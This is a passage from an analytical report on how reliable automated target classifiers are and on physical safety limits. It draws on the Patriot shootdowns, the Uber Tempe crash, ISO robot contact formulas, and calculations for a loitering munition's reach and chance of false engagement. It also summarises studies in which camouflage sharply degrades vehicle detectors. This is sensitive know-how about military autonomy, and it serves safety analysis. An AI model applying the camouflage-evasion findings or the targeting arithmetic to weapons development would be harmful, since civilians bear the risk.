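The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the accident. Before the flight, ground crew checked the jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a transponder that answers coded radio queries, and it appeared to work. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, the pilot began to descend towards the base. The Patriot computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and the symbol on the Patriot crew's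 screen showed it coming straight at them. The battery queried the transponder and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. At 02:48 their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the computer's classification and the destruction of the jet.

The radar seems to have measured the jet's flight correctly. The problem was the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. Programmers had made them broad to cover the many such missiles in the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also thought the computer would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing.

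Several other safeguards failed that night. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. Nobody had loaded the codes for an IFF mode that every coalition aircraft was using. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

Investigators weighed these causes differently. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the shootdown, though other systems might have prevented it if they had worked. The second view seems closer to the truth, because some transponders will always fail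 in a war, so criteria that depend on all of them working are not very safe. The failure was also unsurprising, since the encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly in many training exercises, according to the Defense Science Board. The Board wrote that it was puzzled why nobody had mustered the support to fix the problem properly.

On 2 April, a battery mistook one of two US Navy F/A-18s near Karbala for an Iraqi missile. It notified the headquarters coordinating air defence, and the headquarters also designated the jet's path as a missile track, according to Central Command's findings in a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database. Patriot missiles destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* identifies him as Lieutenant Nathan White.

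People decided to fire on the Tornado, so the attack was not fully autonomous. But the Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic and said the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack much better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of four military accidents, traces the computer's error to a disconnect between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software.

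### How many tests would be enough

Suppose testers show a classifier some number *n* of civilian vehicles and it makes no mistakes. Its true error rate could still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

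(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the error rate, is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Three hundred trials without a mistake therefore show only that the error rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a mistake, or about 47,000 in total if the classifier makes one. Even 1 in 10,000 is not an especially strict standard, because a weapon that encountered 1,000 civilian vehicles a day would produce a false match about every ten days.

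The rule also requires independent trials. A camera can record 30,000 frames of a parked bus in under 20 minutes, but if the classifier gets the first frame right, it will probably get nearly all of them right. The testers would learn only how it performs on that bus that afternoon. They would need thousands of different vehicles, from different angles and in different weather. Strictly speaking, the count starts again when engineers update the software, even if an outside party witnessed every earlier trial.

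Charles Ovink of the UN's disarmament office told a House of Lords inquiry in March 2023 that it was not clear whether any proven methods existed for testing systems that adapt and behave less predictably. He said that two runs of the same test might give different results (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Statistics can handle random variation between runs, given enough runs. He also worried that differences between the test setting and the place of use can cause unpredictable results. This problem is much harder to deal with, because more trials in the wrong setting do not help.

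### Fifty thousand trips and one pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's test fleet had already driven that route about 50,000 times, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

By the rule of three, 50,000 trips without a death would suggest a rate below about 6 deaths per 100,000 trips. This assumes that all the trips were alike and used the same software, which is almost certainly false. The relevant number of trials was the number of people who had crossed in front of the cars away from a crosswalk, which was presumably far smaller.

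The car's computer recorded what its sensors detected and how the software interpreted it. The table follows the investigators' timeline. Lidar sensors measure distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | Did not place her on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (by lidar) | Predicted that the object would stay still |
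| 4.2 | Vehicle | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted that it would drive along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown object | Alternated between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that it would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around it |
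| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No change | The human operator took the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash, and the system reported no faults. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions. Without them, it could not determine that she was walking steadily across the road.

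The Tempe case is a good example of errors that are not independent. A single gap in the design spoiled every reading, so a few seconds of readings could not correct the mistakes, as they might have if the errors had been independent.

Uber told investigators that it had added the one-second delay in braking because of the opposite error: false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own automatic braking to switch off during tests. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the woman's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results probably overstate the system's performance a little, because Volvo simulated sensors that worked ideally.

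The human operator was supposed to be the last safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version, which identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before it, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. This suggests that Uber fixed the fault, but it is weak evidence that the software would detect other unusual pedestrians in time, because the engineers already knew about this one when they changed the software.

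### Why war is harder to test for

Uber chose its routes, mapped them in advance and didn't face anyone trying to fool its cars. An army has few of these advantages. Its classifier may have to work in smoke or snow, on terrain its makers never photographed, and with dirty or damaged lenses. It may also have to identify vehicles with parts shot off and civilian cars covered in mud.

*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2016 report by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists possible causes of failure that experts discussed at a meeting of the institute. Some can occur without enemy action, such as a change in the environment after launch or a civilian object that resembles a target. Others are deliberate, such as jamming, sending false signals and using civilians as shields.

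Signals from friendly equipment can also create false targets. Around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot radars mistook signals from friendly radar aircraft, jamming pods on fighters and airport radars for targets, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. Soldiers hung makeshift shrouds on the backs of the radars, and engineers changed the software. Early in the war, computers directed the batteries' responses automatically, but Patriot units later switched to a manual mode in which operators decided when to fire. Tests on a range without this friendly equipment would probably not have revealed the problem.

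Repeatedly testing and adjusting a system at the same range can make it less accurate elsewhere. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a model that engineers train on many landscapes but test only in temperate Europe. As they keep adjusting it to do well in those tests, its scores will rise, but it may get worse at recognising things in the tropics, even though its training included tropical scenes.

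Error rates are even harder to measure when the enemy adapts, because an opposing army, unlike rain, will look for a classifier's weak points. Suppose a classifier fails on one arrangement of netting in 10,000, and the enemy discovers which one. Soldiers will then use that arrangement on every vehicle they have, and the error rate for those vehicles could approach 100%. Randomly chosen trials cannot rule this out, however many are run, because the enemy picks the arrangement deliberately.

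### What recent tests found

The clearest published figure on deception comes from *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), which describes camouflage designed with image-editing software to defeat vehicle detectors. In one experiment, the researchers pasted camouflaged vehicles into photographs with new backgrounds, weather and seasons. A standard detector's average precision was 99.5% on ordinary pictures of the vehicles and 38.2% on the camouflaged versions. Average precision rewards a detector for finding the vehicles without reporting things that aren't there. Real paint on real vehicles might work less well than these edited images. Still, the detector's near-perfect score in ordinary conditions was clearly a poor guide to its performance against camouflage.

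Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from the Dutch research institute TNO, studied ordinary military camouflage in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They began with 360 photographs of 15 kinds of uncamouflaged military vehicle and tested detectors on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones. Detectors trained only on uncamouflaged vehicles did substantially worse on the camouflaged ones.

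The team then used generative AI to paint camouflage onto the training photographs. This raised the detector's score by 20.1 points out of 100 for vehicles under foliage and by 14.4 points for those under netting. The gain was only 4.4 points for multi-spectral camouflage, which armies use to hide from several kinds of sensor at once, and the researchers first had to train the image generator further on real examples. The method looks useful when engineers know what the enemy's camouflage looks like, but much less useful against patterns that nobody has photographed yet.

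Weather can have a similar effect. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025), also from TNO, tested models on photographs of 18 kinds of military vehicle, with grey shapes covering more and more of each picture. Some shapes were large blocks or bars, like a tree or fence in front of the vehicle. Others were fine specks and streaks that imitated snow and rain. One of the stronger models identified 81% of the vehicles in clear pictures. With about 80% of the picture covered, its accuracy fell by about 22 percentage points for bars and by 60 points for rain streaks.

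The same study shows how a single test score can mislead a buyer. The researchers trained one model further on their own vehicle photographs, and its accuracy on clear pictures rose from 55.6% to 88.0%. But its accuracy then fell much faster than before as they added snow. Judging by the published figures, its average accuracy across all levels of snow, from none to total cover, rose only from about 30% to 32%.

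The detector that scores best in ordinary tests may not be the best one in the field. *SULAND v2* (2026) tested software for spotting landmines on the ground, and the ranking of the detectors changed between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Larger models did not consistently perform better after the change. Van Woerden and colleagues, however, found that larger models in the same family performed better on obscured pictures, so size may help with some changes in conditions and not others.

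We can learn less about civilian safety from these studies than their subject suggests. Both TNO datasets contain only military vehicles, so the researchers measured whether software could tell one kind from another, and their results include no false match rate for buses or lorries. Most of the camouflage photographs were taken close up and from ground level, whereas loitering munitions detect targets from the air. The samples are also small. Even a perfect score on 303 photographs would show only that the error rate was probably below 1%, and a 1% error rate made half the strikes wrong in the road example. The studies don't show whether soldiers would have made more or fewer mistakes. Armed forces may have better detectors and far larger collections of images, but outsiders can't check secret results.

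### Missing figures from Ukraine

There seem to be no public error rates for autonomous targeting in Ukraine, which should be the best source of evidence on how it performs in war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list both the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian four-rotor drone, and the Lancet as deployed, but they give no figures for how often either one picks the wrong target.

Hit counts alone are not enough to calculate how often the software is wrong. An investigator also needs the number of civilian objects it examined and correctly ignored, to calculate a false match rate, and the number of real targets the drone flew past, to calculate a missed detection rate. In-flight video could supply both numbers, but armies have good reasons to publish footage of successful strikes and withhold the rest. A high hit rate could also be due more to the operators than to the classifier where operators can steer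 a drone close to its target before the software takes over, as they reportedly did in Zaporizhzhia.

### Confidence scores and alarms for unfamiliar scenes

Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each label, so designers can make a weapon attack only when the score is above, say, 95%. This should prevent some attacks on blurred or half-hidden objects. A label that keeps changing is another sign that the classifier may be wrong. The car in Tempe might have stopped in time if its software had slowed it down when the labels alternated.

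Classifiers can be confident and wrong. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) notes that the networks used in automated driving can assign high confidence to physically impossible results, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) uses the term "silent failure" for a machine that acts with high apparent confidence on a false picture of the world. In one example, a warehouse robot drives into an aisle because its out-of-date map shows the aisle as clear, and no component reports a fault. The paper's author, who runs a company called STATE16, argues that a model's own probability for an action should never count as proof that the action is safe.

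A confidence score that is accurate in testing can be wrong in the field because it depends on the base rate, which here is the share of vehicles that are military. On a test range with 100 military and 100 civilian vehicles, the hypothetical classifier from the road example makes 90 correct matches and one false one, so engineers could reasonably label each match as 99% certain. On the road, only 9 of 19 matches are correct, or 47%. The weapon would still report 99% unless someone corrected the score for the new mix of traffic.

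Another safeguard is an out-of-distribution alarm, which compares each new reading with the training data and gives a warning when the two differ too much. Pavlitska and colleagues recommend such alarms, along with estimates of uncertainty, to reduce the risk from unfamiliar objects, while Or treats them as one piece of evidence among several that a machine should weigh before it acts. Such an alarm has a reasonable chance of detecting that a classifier trained in forests is now operating in a desert.

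An alarm for unusual readings is much less likely to be set off by the wrong object if that object looks familiar. In the Red Cross's example of the utility trucks, the fleeing civilians' trucks would closely resemble the training pictures. A good decoy is designed to resemble them too. The Tornado also fitted the computer's criteria for a missile. And if the sensors miss a bystander entirely, there is no unusual reading to set off the alarm.

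Testers also have to measure the alarm's own false alarms and misses, which takes the same large numbers of trials. They have to choose which unfamiliar scenes to try, but the most dangerous ones may be scenes nobody has thought of. If the alarm goes off too often, users will be tempted to mute it, much as Uber delayed its car's braking.

An alarm is most useful when the weapon has a safe way to respond. A loitering munition can usually hold its fire and at worst lose the target. Waiting is more dangerous for a Patriot crew with a minute to decide whether a missile is coming straight at them, because they may die if the computer has identified it correctly.

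## Safety limits for civilian robots that do not trust their sensors

A delivery robot that cannot tell a child from a bollard can still avoid hitting either one if it brakes for both. Civilian engineers often assume that a robot will sometimes misidentify what is in front of it, and choose limits on speed, distance and energy that protect people anyway. These limits still rest on assumptions, such as how fast a person can walk or whether a laser works in fog, but those assumptions are much easier to inspect than a neural network.

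### Stopping distance

Suppose a robot travels at speed *v*, takes a time *t* to react to an obstacle, and then brakes with deceleration *a*. It covers a distance *vt* while reacting and *v*²/2*a* while braking, so its stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

If the sensors reliably detect obstacles at range *d*, solving for *v* gives the highest safe speed:

*v* = −*at* + √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*)

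With a range of 10 metres, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², the highest speed at which the robot can stop within that range is about 7.8 m/s, or 28 km/h. At that speed, it travels 3.9 metres while reacting and 6.1 metres while braking.

Doubling the range to 20 metres raises the safe speed only to 11.9 m/s, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At the original 10 metres, a wet road that halves the braking lowers the safe speed from 7.8 m/s to 5.9 m/s. A robot driving at 7.8 m/s on that road would need about 16 metres to stop, so engineers have to calculate the limit from the worst braking they expect. The formula also assumes that the obstacle stays still. Even on a dry road, the robot takes about two seconds to stop from 7.8 m/s, and a person walking towards it could cover three metres in that time.

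The formula doesn't depend on what the obstacle is. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) make this argument formally in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, for a vehicle that must reach a destination without entering any space that an obstacle occupies. Whether it succeeds depends only on the combined space the obstacles take up, so the vehicle doesn't need to tell the obstacles apart or know what they are. Classification helps a car predict where a cyclist will go and drive more smoothly, but a car can avoid a collision without it. The Uber car in Tempe had detected the woman in time to brake.

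Bansal and colleagues then chose Depth Clustering, a detection method simple enough to analyse fully. The program uses lidar readings to separate flat ground from everything that sticks up from it. The lidar in their example has 64 lasers stacked vertically at slightly different angles. On a flat road, neighbouring lasers hit points at the same height. If one laser hits an obstacle instead, the line between its point and the neighbouring laser's point tilts upwards. The program reports an obstacle if the tilt changes by more than 10 degrees.

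Since the laser angles are known, geometry gives the height of the shortest obstacle the program is certain to detect at each distance. In the cases the researchers plotted, this height was less than half a metre throughout the lidar's 75-metre range. A regulator could use such a result to set a speed limit. If every vehicle and structure on a road is at least a certain height, the geometry gives the distance at which a car will detect them, and the stopping formula gives the car's maximum safe speed.

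The researchers also tried the program on 16 clear-weather scenes from the public driving data of Waymo, a robotaxi company. The scenes contained 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision and were not too close for the main lidar. An automated check passed 7,402 detections and flagged the other 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected those 163 by hand and concluded that the program had detected them all. In 153 cases the label in the data was misplaced or larger than the real object, and in the other ten the program had split a vehicle into pieces.

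No misses in 7,565 trials would suggest a miss rate below about 1 in 2,500 by the rule of three. The evidence is weaker than that because the same vehicles appear in successive frames. For example, all ten split detections came from a single vehicle. The researchers also judged the disputed cases themselves.

The geometric proof is more valuable than the count, but it holds only under certain conditions. The laser light has to return to the sensor, which may not happen in fog, rain, smoke or dust, or when the obstacle is extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent. At least one laser also has to hit the ground in front of the obstacle, so the car needs extra sensors for anything closer than about seven metres. People can understand these weaknesses and plan around them, for example by keeping the car parked in fog, but they can't avoid a neural network's blind spot without knowing what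 it is.

### Keeping people and robots apart

Factory robots often work at arm's length from people, where a few centimetres matter. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It contains a formula for the minimum distance between robot and person, and limits on force and pressure when they touch.

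ISO has since moved this material into ISO 10218-2:2025, its standard for installing industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the old and new texts. The separation formula is now binding. The force and pressure limits are in an annex that is formally only informative, although the main text refers to it. Installers must now measure contact forces and pressures.

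*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical installation, which uses a laser scanner and two zones. The robot runs at full speed while the outer zone is clear. It slows steadily as someone crosses that zone, and stops when they reach the inner one. If the outer zone began two metres from the robot and the inner one at one metre, the robot would run at half speed when a person stood 1.5 metres away. The scanner measures only distance, so a trolley in the same place would slow the robot by the same amount.

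The size of the inner zone comes from the protective separation distance. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, write it as

*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *b* + *C* + *z*ᵣ + *z*ₛ

- *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) is how far a person can move while the robot reacts and stops.
- *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
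- *b* is the robot's braking distance.
- *C* is the intrusion distance, an allowance for how far a hand or arm could get into the zone before the sensor registers it.
- *z*ᵣ and *z*ₛ cover errors in the measured positions of the robot and the person.

Kim and colleagues assumed that a person moves at up to 2 m/s and that their robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.01 seconds. With these and their other values, a robot arm moving at 0.5 m/s needs a protective distance of about 54 centimetres. Of that distance, 22 centimetres come from the person's movement, 21 from the intrusion distance and only about five from the robot's own movement.

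The required distance therefore depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses only 0.8 m/s because its workspace is small. With that value, Kim and colleagues' distance would shrink to about 40 centimetres. Misclassification can't make this kind of limit fail, but a worker tripping and falling towards the robot might.

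Designers can shorten the distance between robots and people by predicting people's movements more precisely. According to Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, standard systems assume that a person keeps moving at constant velocity, which causes unnecessary stops. Their software also uses the person's acceleration to predict how close the person and robot will get during the robot's worst-case stop. They report that in tests on a real industrial arm, it kept the robot productive while complying with the ISO guidelines. However, the robot now depends on acceleration, which is harder to measure, and a poor estimate could let it get too close.

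### From pain thresholds to speed limits

When contact is likely, engineers assume that the robot will hit someone and limit how much it can hurt them. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace how ISO's limits were derived and criticise several steps.

Most of the data come from the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults to find out when pressure becomes painful. They pressed slowly, but a moving robot arm strikes quickly, and people tolerate more force when it is brief. ISO therefore doubles the limits for contacts shorter than half a second, except on the face, skull and forehead.

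To turn a force into a speed, ISO treats the robot and the body part as two masses, *m*ᵣ and *m*ₕ, with a spring between them that represents soft tissue. On impact the spring compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed, which is when the force peaks. At that moment the spring holds energy μ*v*²/2, where *v* is the impact speed and μ = *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ/(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ). A spring of stiffness *k* pushing back with force *F* holds *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force within a limit *F*:

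*v* = *F*/√(μ*k*)

In an invented example, a robot with an effective mass of 6 kg hits a forearm with an effective mass of 3 kg. The tissue has a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, and the force limit for a brief contact is 200 newtons. The reduced mass μ is then 2 kg, and the robot may move at up to 0.63 m/s.

If the forearm is against a wall, it can't recoil, so μ rises to the robot's full 6 kg. The contact may also last longer than half a second, which halves the force limit to 100 newtons. The safe speed drops to 0.18 m/s. ISO's method uses the lower force limit for a trapped body part but doesn't change μ, so it would allow 0.32 m/s. Zanella and colleagues think this may underestimate the danger, especially for the neck, hands and arms.

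Other inputs are uncertain too. ISO estimates the robot's effective mass as its load plus half the mass of its moving parts, but the effective mass actually depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the blow. The estimate is usually too cautious, but in some poses it isn't cautious enough. The force limits assume a contact area of up to one square centimetre, so the speed may be higher for a blunt surface that spreads the force and must be lower for a sharp tool that concentrates it.

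The biggest difficulty is that the speed limit depends on which part of the body the robot will hit, which the robot may not be able to detect. Zanella and colleagues calculated limits for the Franka Emika Panda, a lightweight arm. If the person is free to recoil, the average limit is about 2.2 m/s for hands and 1.5 m/s for the chest, but only 0.22 m/s for the face. A robot that cannot identify body parts must always obey the limit for the face. When calculated with ISO's estimate of the robot's mass, that limit is 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if the person could be trapped.

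Distrusting the sensors can make a robot more than ten times slower. According to Zanella and colleagues, most factories accept some loss of speed, partly because systems that track people are not reliable enough yet and partly because many smaller firms prefer something simple and cheap.

### Limits on energy

A moving object has kinetic energy *E* = *mv*²/2, so limiting a robot's kinetic energy also limits its speed. A hypothetical 60 kg delivery robot limited to 15 joules could move no faster than about 0.7 m/s, a slow walking pace.

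Fifteen joules is close to a limit in the US rules for drones that fly over people. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires that any injury a Category 2 drone causes be less severe than one from a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds of energy, or 14.9 joules. For Category 3 drones, the limit in the current federal regulations is 25 foot-pounds, or 33.9 joules (eCFR, *Category 3 operations*).

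These limits are demanding for drones, since a 1 kg drone has 11 foot-pounds of energy after falling only 1.5 metres. But the rules limit the severity of the injury, so a drone with more energy could still qualify if it crumples on impact and transfers less of it to the person. Energy is also a poor guide to cuts, and the Category 3 rule separately bans exposed rotating parts that would lacerate skin. In the Federal Register (2021), the agency compared its reasoning to US rules on car windows, which cover cuts to the face because they can be disfiguring, even though they are relatively minor injuries.

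Kim and colleagues checked the energy of a working factory robot against separate thresholds for different parts of the human body. Their employer, Neuromeka, installed the two-armed robot on an electric-motor production line in Pohang, South Korea, where it inserted and soldered cables. The robot worked without a fence and made 108 motors in just over five hours. When its safety monitor detected something nearby, it slowed to 70% of its normal speed, and it stopped if the object came closer.

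At the reduced speed, the more energetic arm had at most 0.295 joules of kinetic energy. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the same arm would have about 0.6 joules at normal speed. The table compares both figures with the thresholds the researchers used. Its last column is an estimate based on that relationship.

| Part of the body | Threshold | Share of threshold at reduced speed | Estimated share at normal speed |
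|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.11 J | 268% | 550% |
| Hand | 0.49 J | 60% | 120% |
| Lower arm | 1.30 J | 23% | 46% |
| Upper arm | 1.50 J | 20% | 40% |
| Chest | 1.60 J | 18% | 38% |

The researchers considered a blow to the face unlikely because the robot works between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor, below the average person's head. That assumption seems reasonable for a standing worker but not for one who bends down to pick up a cable. They note that slowing the robot to about 43% of its normal speed would bring it within the threshold for the face too.

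According to the hand figures, the robot is within the threshold at reduced speed but probably exceeds it at normal speed. It slows down only if the monitor, a neural network, detects the worker, so the physical limit on energy depends partly on perception. A permanent speed cap would remove this dependence but slow production.

### Why a threshold may not apply to another kind of impact

The drone limit of 15 joules is about 50 times the factory robot's peak energy and more than 130 times the threshold for the face. If the 60 kg delivery robot had to meet the face threshold, it could move no faster than 6 centimetres per second. Much of the gap arises because the drone rules address injury severity, while ISO's contact limits start from the onset of pain.

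Even for a single purpose, the same energy can have very different effects. Zanella and colleagues give the example of a needle, which concentrates its energy on a tiny area and causes sharp pain, and a foam ball, which spreads the same energy out and may not hurt. They also note that energy thresholds for injury come largely from tests on dead bodies and crash-test dummies and from reconstructions of accidents. These methods can show when a skull fractures but are much less informative about bruises.

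*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) treats published tolerances as reference values for the conditions in which researchers measured them. Trapped limbs, sharp tools, hot surfaces and unusually vulnerable people, such as premature babies, need separate criteria. For example, one of the Pohang robot's arms holds a soldering iron, but the robot's energy figures are for blunt contact with someone who is free to move, so they don't cover burns.

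An engineer who takes a threshold from a study should check what hit the test subjects, where it hit them, whether they could recoil, and whether the researchers measured pain or injury. If any of these differ in the engineer's own application, the threshold may be far too high or needlessly low.

### A simple layer that can overrule the controller

Many robots can move faster and hit harder than these limits allow. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* that a former safety engineer at Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, alleged in a lawsuit that the company's robots could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The safety of people near a robot that powerful depends on whatever limits its speed and force.

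One solution is to put a simple safety layer between the robot's main controller and its motors. Suppose a learned controller requests a speed of 1.2 m/s. The layer reads the distance to the nearest object, calculates a limit of 0.4 m/s, and sends 0.4 m/s to the motors. The limit doesn't depend on how the controller chose its speed. If the distance sensor fails, the layer applies the brakes.

Engineers can retrain the controller every week without retesting the safety layer, as long as they do not change the layer, its sensors or the brakes. The layer can also be simple enough to certify. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2 generally required safety functions to meet performance level d, a reliability grade that corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The 2025 edition sets minimum grades for specific functions. It also requires checksums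 that reveal changes to the safety settings, and protection against unauthorised access. But a reliability grade covers faults in the equipment, and a layer that works perfectly will still enforce the wrong limit if an engineer enters the wrong walking speed.

The Pohang monitor is not a certified layer of this kind, and Kim and colleagues call it a research prototype. They used a neural network because it slowed production less. In a simulation based on recorded factory data, their monitor added 9% to production time, while a simple rule that stopped the robot whenever the lidar detected anything within 20 centimetres of the table added 23%. The simple rule is much easier to verify, but managers who have to meet production targets will be tempted to use the network.

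*Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes putting the lowest layer in hardware, with circuits close to a drone's motors that limit thrust and restrict movement whatever the software above them commands. This would protect against hacked or faulty software as well as bad classification. The design is a concept, and they have not built a prototype.

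A safety layer can also act too late. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a layer that intervenes only at the edge of safety may have no safe command left to give. A car travelling at 20 m/s with a wall 10 metres ahead will hit the wall whatever the layer does, so the speed limit has to apply before the wall comes into range. People can also turn a layer off, as Uber did with Volvo's automatic braking.

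Designers also have to decide what the robot should do when something goes wrong. Yang and colleagues describe a robotaxi in San Francisco that dragged a pedestrian across a street because its software misclassified the situation and pulled over instead of staying still. A rule to stay still after any collision would not have depended on that classification. Such a rule would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic, but that is usually a much smaller problem.

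### Why contact limits do not work for weapons

ISO 10218-1 excludes military robots, as Hartmann and colleagues note. The contact limits in its companion standard would not work for weapons anyway, because they are set to prevent injury and a weapon is meant to cause it. The limit for hands is half a joule, while a kilogram of TNT releases about four million joules.

A delivery robot can brake for every object it detects, because stopping is the right response to both a child and a bollard. An autonomous weapon cannot use the same rule, since one that held its fire whenever it detected an object would never attack. It has to respond differently to a bus and a troop carrier, which requires the classification that civilian engineers have managed to avoid.

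An independent safety layer is more useful. It can disarm a munition after twenty minutes or block a second attack regardless of the classifier's output, although it can't determine whether a target is lawful. Designers can limit where, when, and how many times a weapon strikes, but they can't make a strike harmless to the people it hits.

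## Calculating limits on a weapon's area, time and number of attacks

Suppose the unit hunting enemy personnel carriers has a loitering munition with one warhead, a speed of 30 m/s and a battery that lasts 30 minutes. These figures are nearly enough to calculate how far away the munition could strike and how many attacks it could make, without knowing anything about its classifier. Estimating how many people it is likely to kill by mistake takes much more information. No published weapons standard seems to set out the whole calculation, so the arithmetic for this invented munition is only an illustration, though some of the formulas come from US Air Force researchers.

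### How far the munition can fly

In still air, a munition with speed *v* and flight time *T* can reach any point within a distance *vT*, which is a disc of area π(*vT*)². Thirty minutes at 30 m/s gives a reach of 54 km and an area of about 9,200 km², roughly the size of Cyprus. Cutting the flight time to five minutes reduces the reach to 9 km and the area to about 250 km². This sixfold cut in time makes the area 36 times smaller because area is proportional to the square of flight time.

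Wind and gliding can both extend the munition's reach. A steady wind of 10 m/s could carry it another 18 km in 30 minutes. A planner who doesn't know the wind direction has to allow for 72 km in every direction, or about 16,300 km². The munition may also glide after its battery runs out. If it starts from a height of 500 metres and moves ten metres forward for every metre it drops, it will travel another 5 km. For the five-minute flight, the extra 5 km more than doubles the area within reach. The calculation should therefore use the top speed, the strongest wind in which the unit would launch, and the longest glide, unless something brings the munition down at the time limit.

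The unit believes the carriers are inside a 2 km by 2 km square, and it declares that square as the containment area, outside which the weapon must be unable to attack. The square covers 4 km², about 1/2,300 of the disc's area. But if a false satellite signal leads the munition out of the square, only its battery limits how far it can go.

A careful commander would check both areas. Suppose the nearest town is 12 km from the launch point, and the munition could get there in five minutes with the wind behind it. To protect the town from a navigation failure, the whole flight, including the glide, has to last less than five minutes.

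Flight time also determines how much ground the munition can search. If its sensors cover a strip 200 metres wide, it searches 4 km² in about 11 minutes. With a 30-minute battery, it could search the square nearly three times, and each pass would give it another chance to misidentify a vehicle that had turned or just arrived. A 12-minute limit would let it search the whole square once and remove those extra chances.

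### The chance of attacking a civilian vehicle

Suppose the munition passes 50 civilian vehicles and uses the classifier from the earlier road example, which mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones. The chance that it classifies all 50 correctly is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one false match is about 40%. If there are no personnel carriers in the square, the chance of a false engagement is also about 40%, because the munition attacks the first match it finds.

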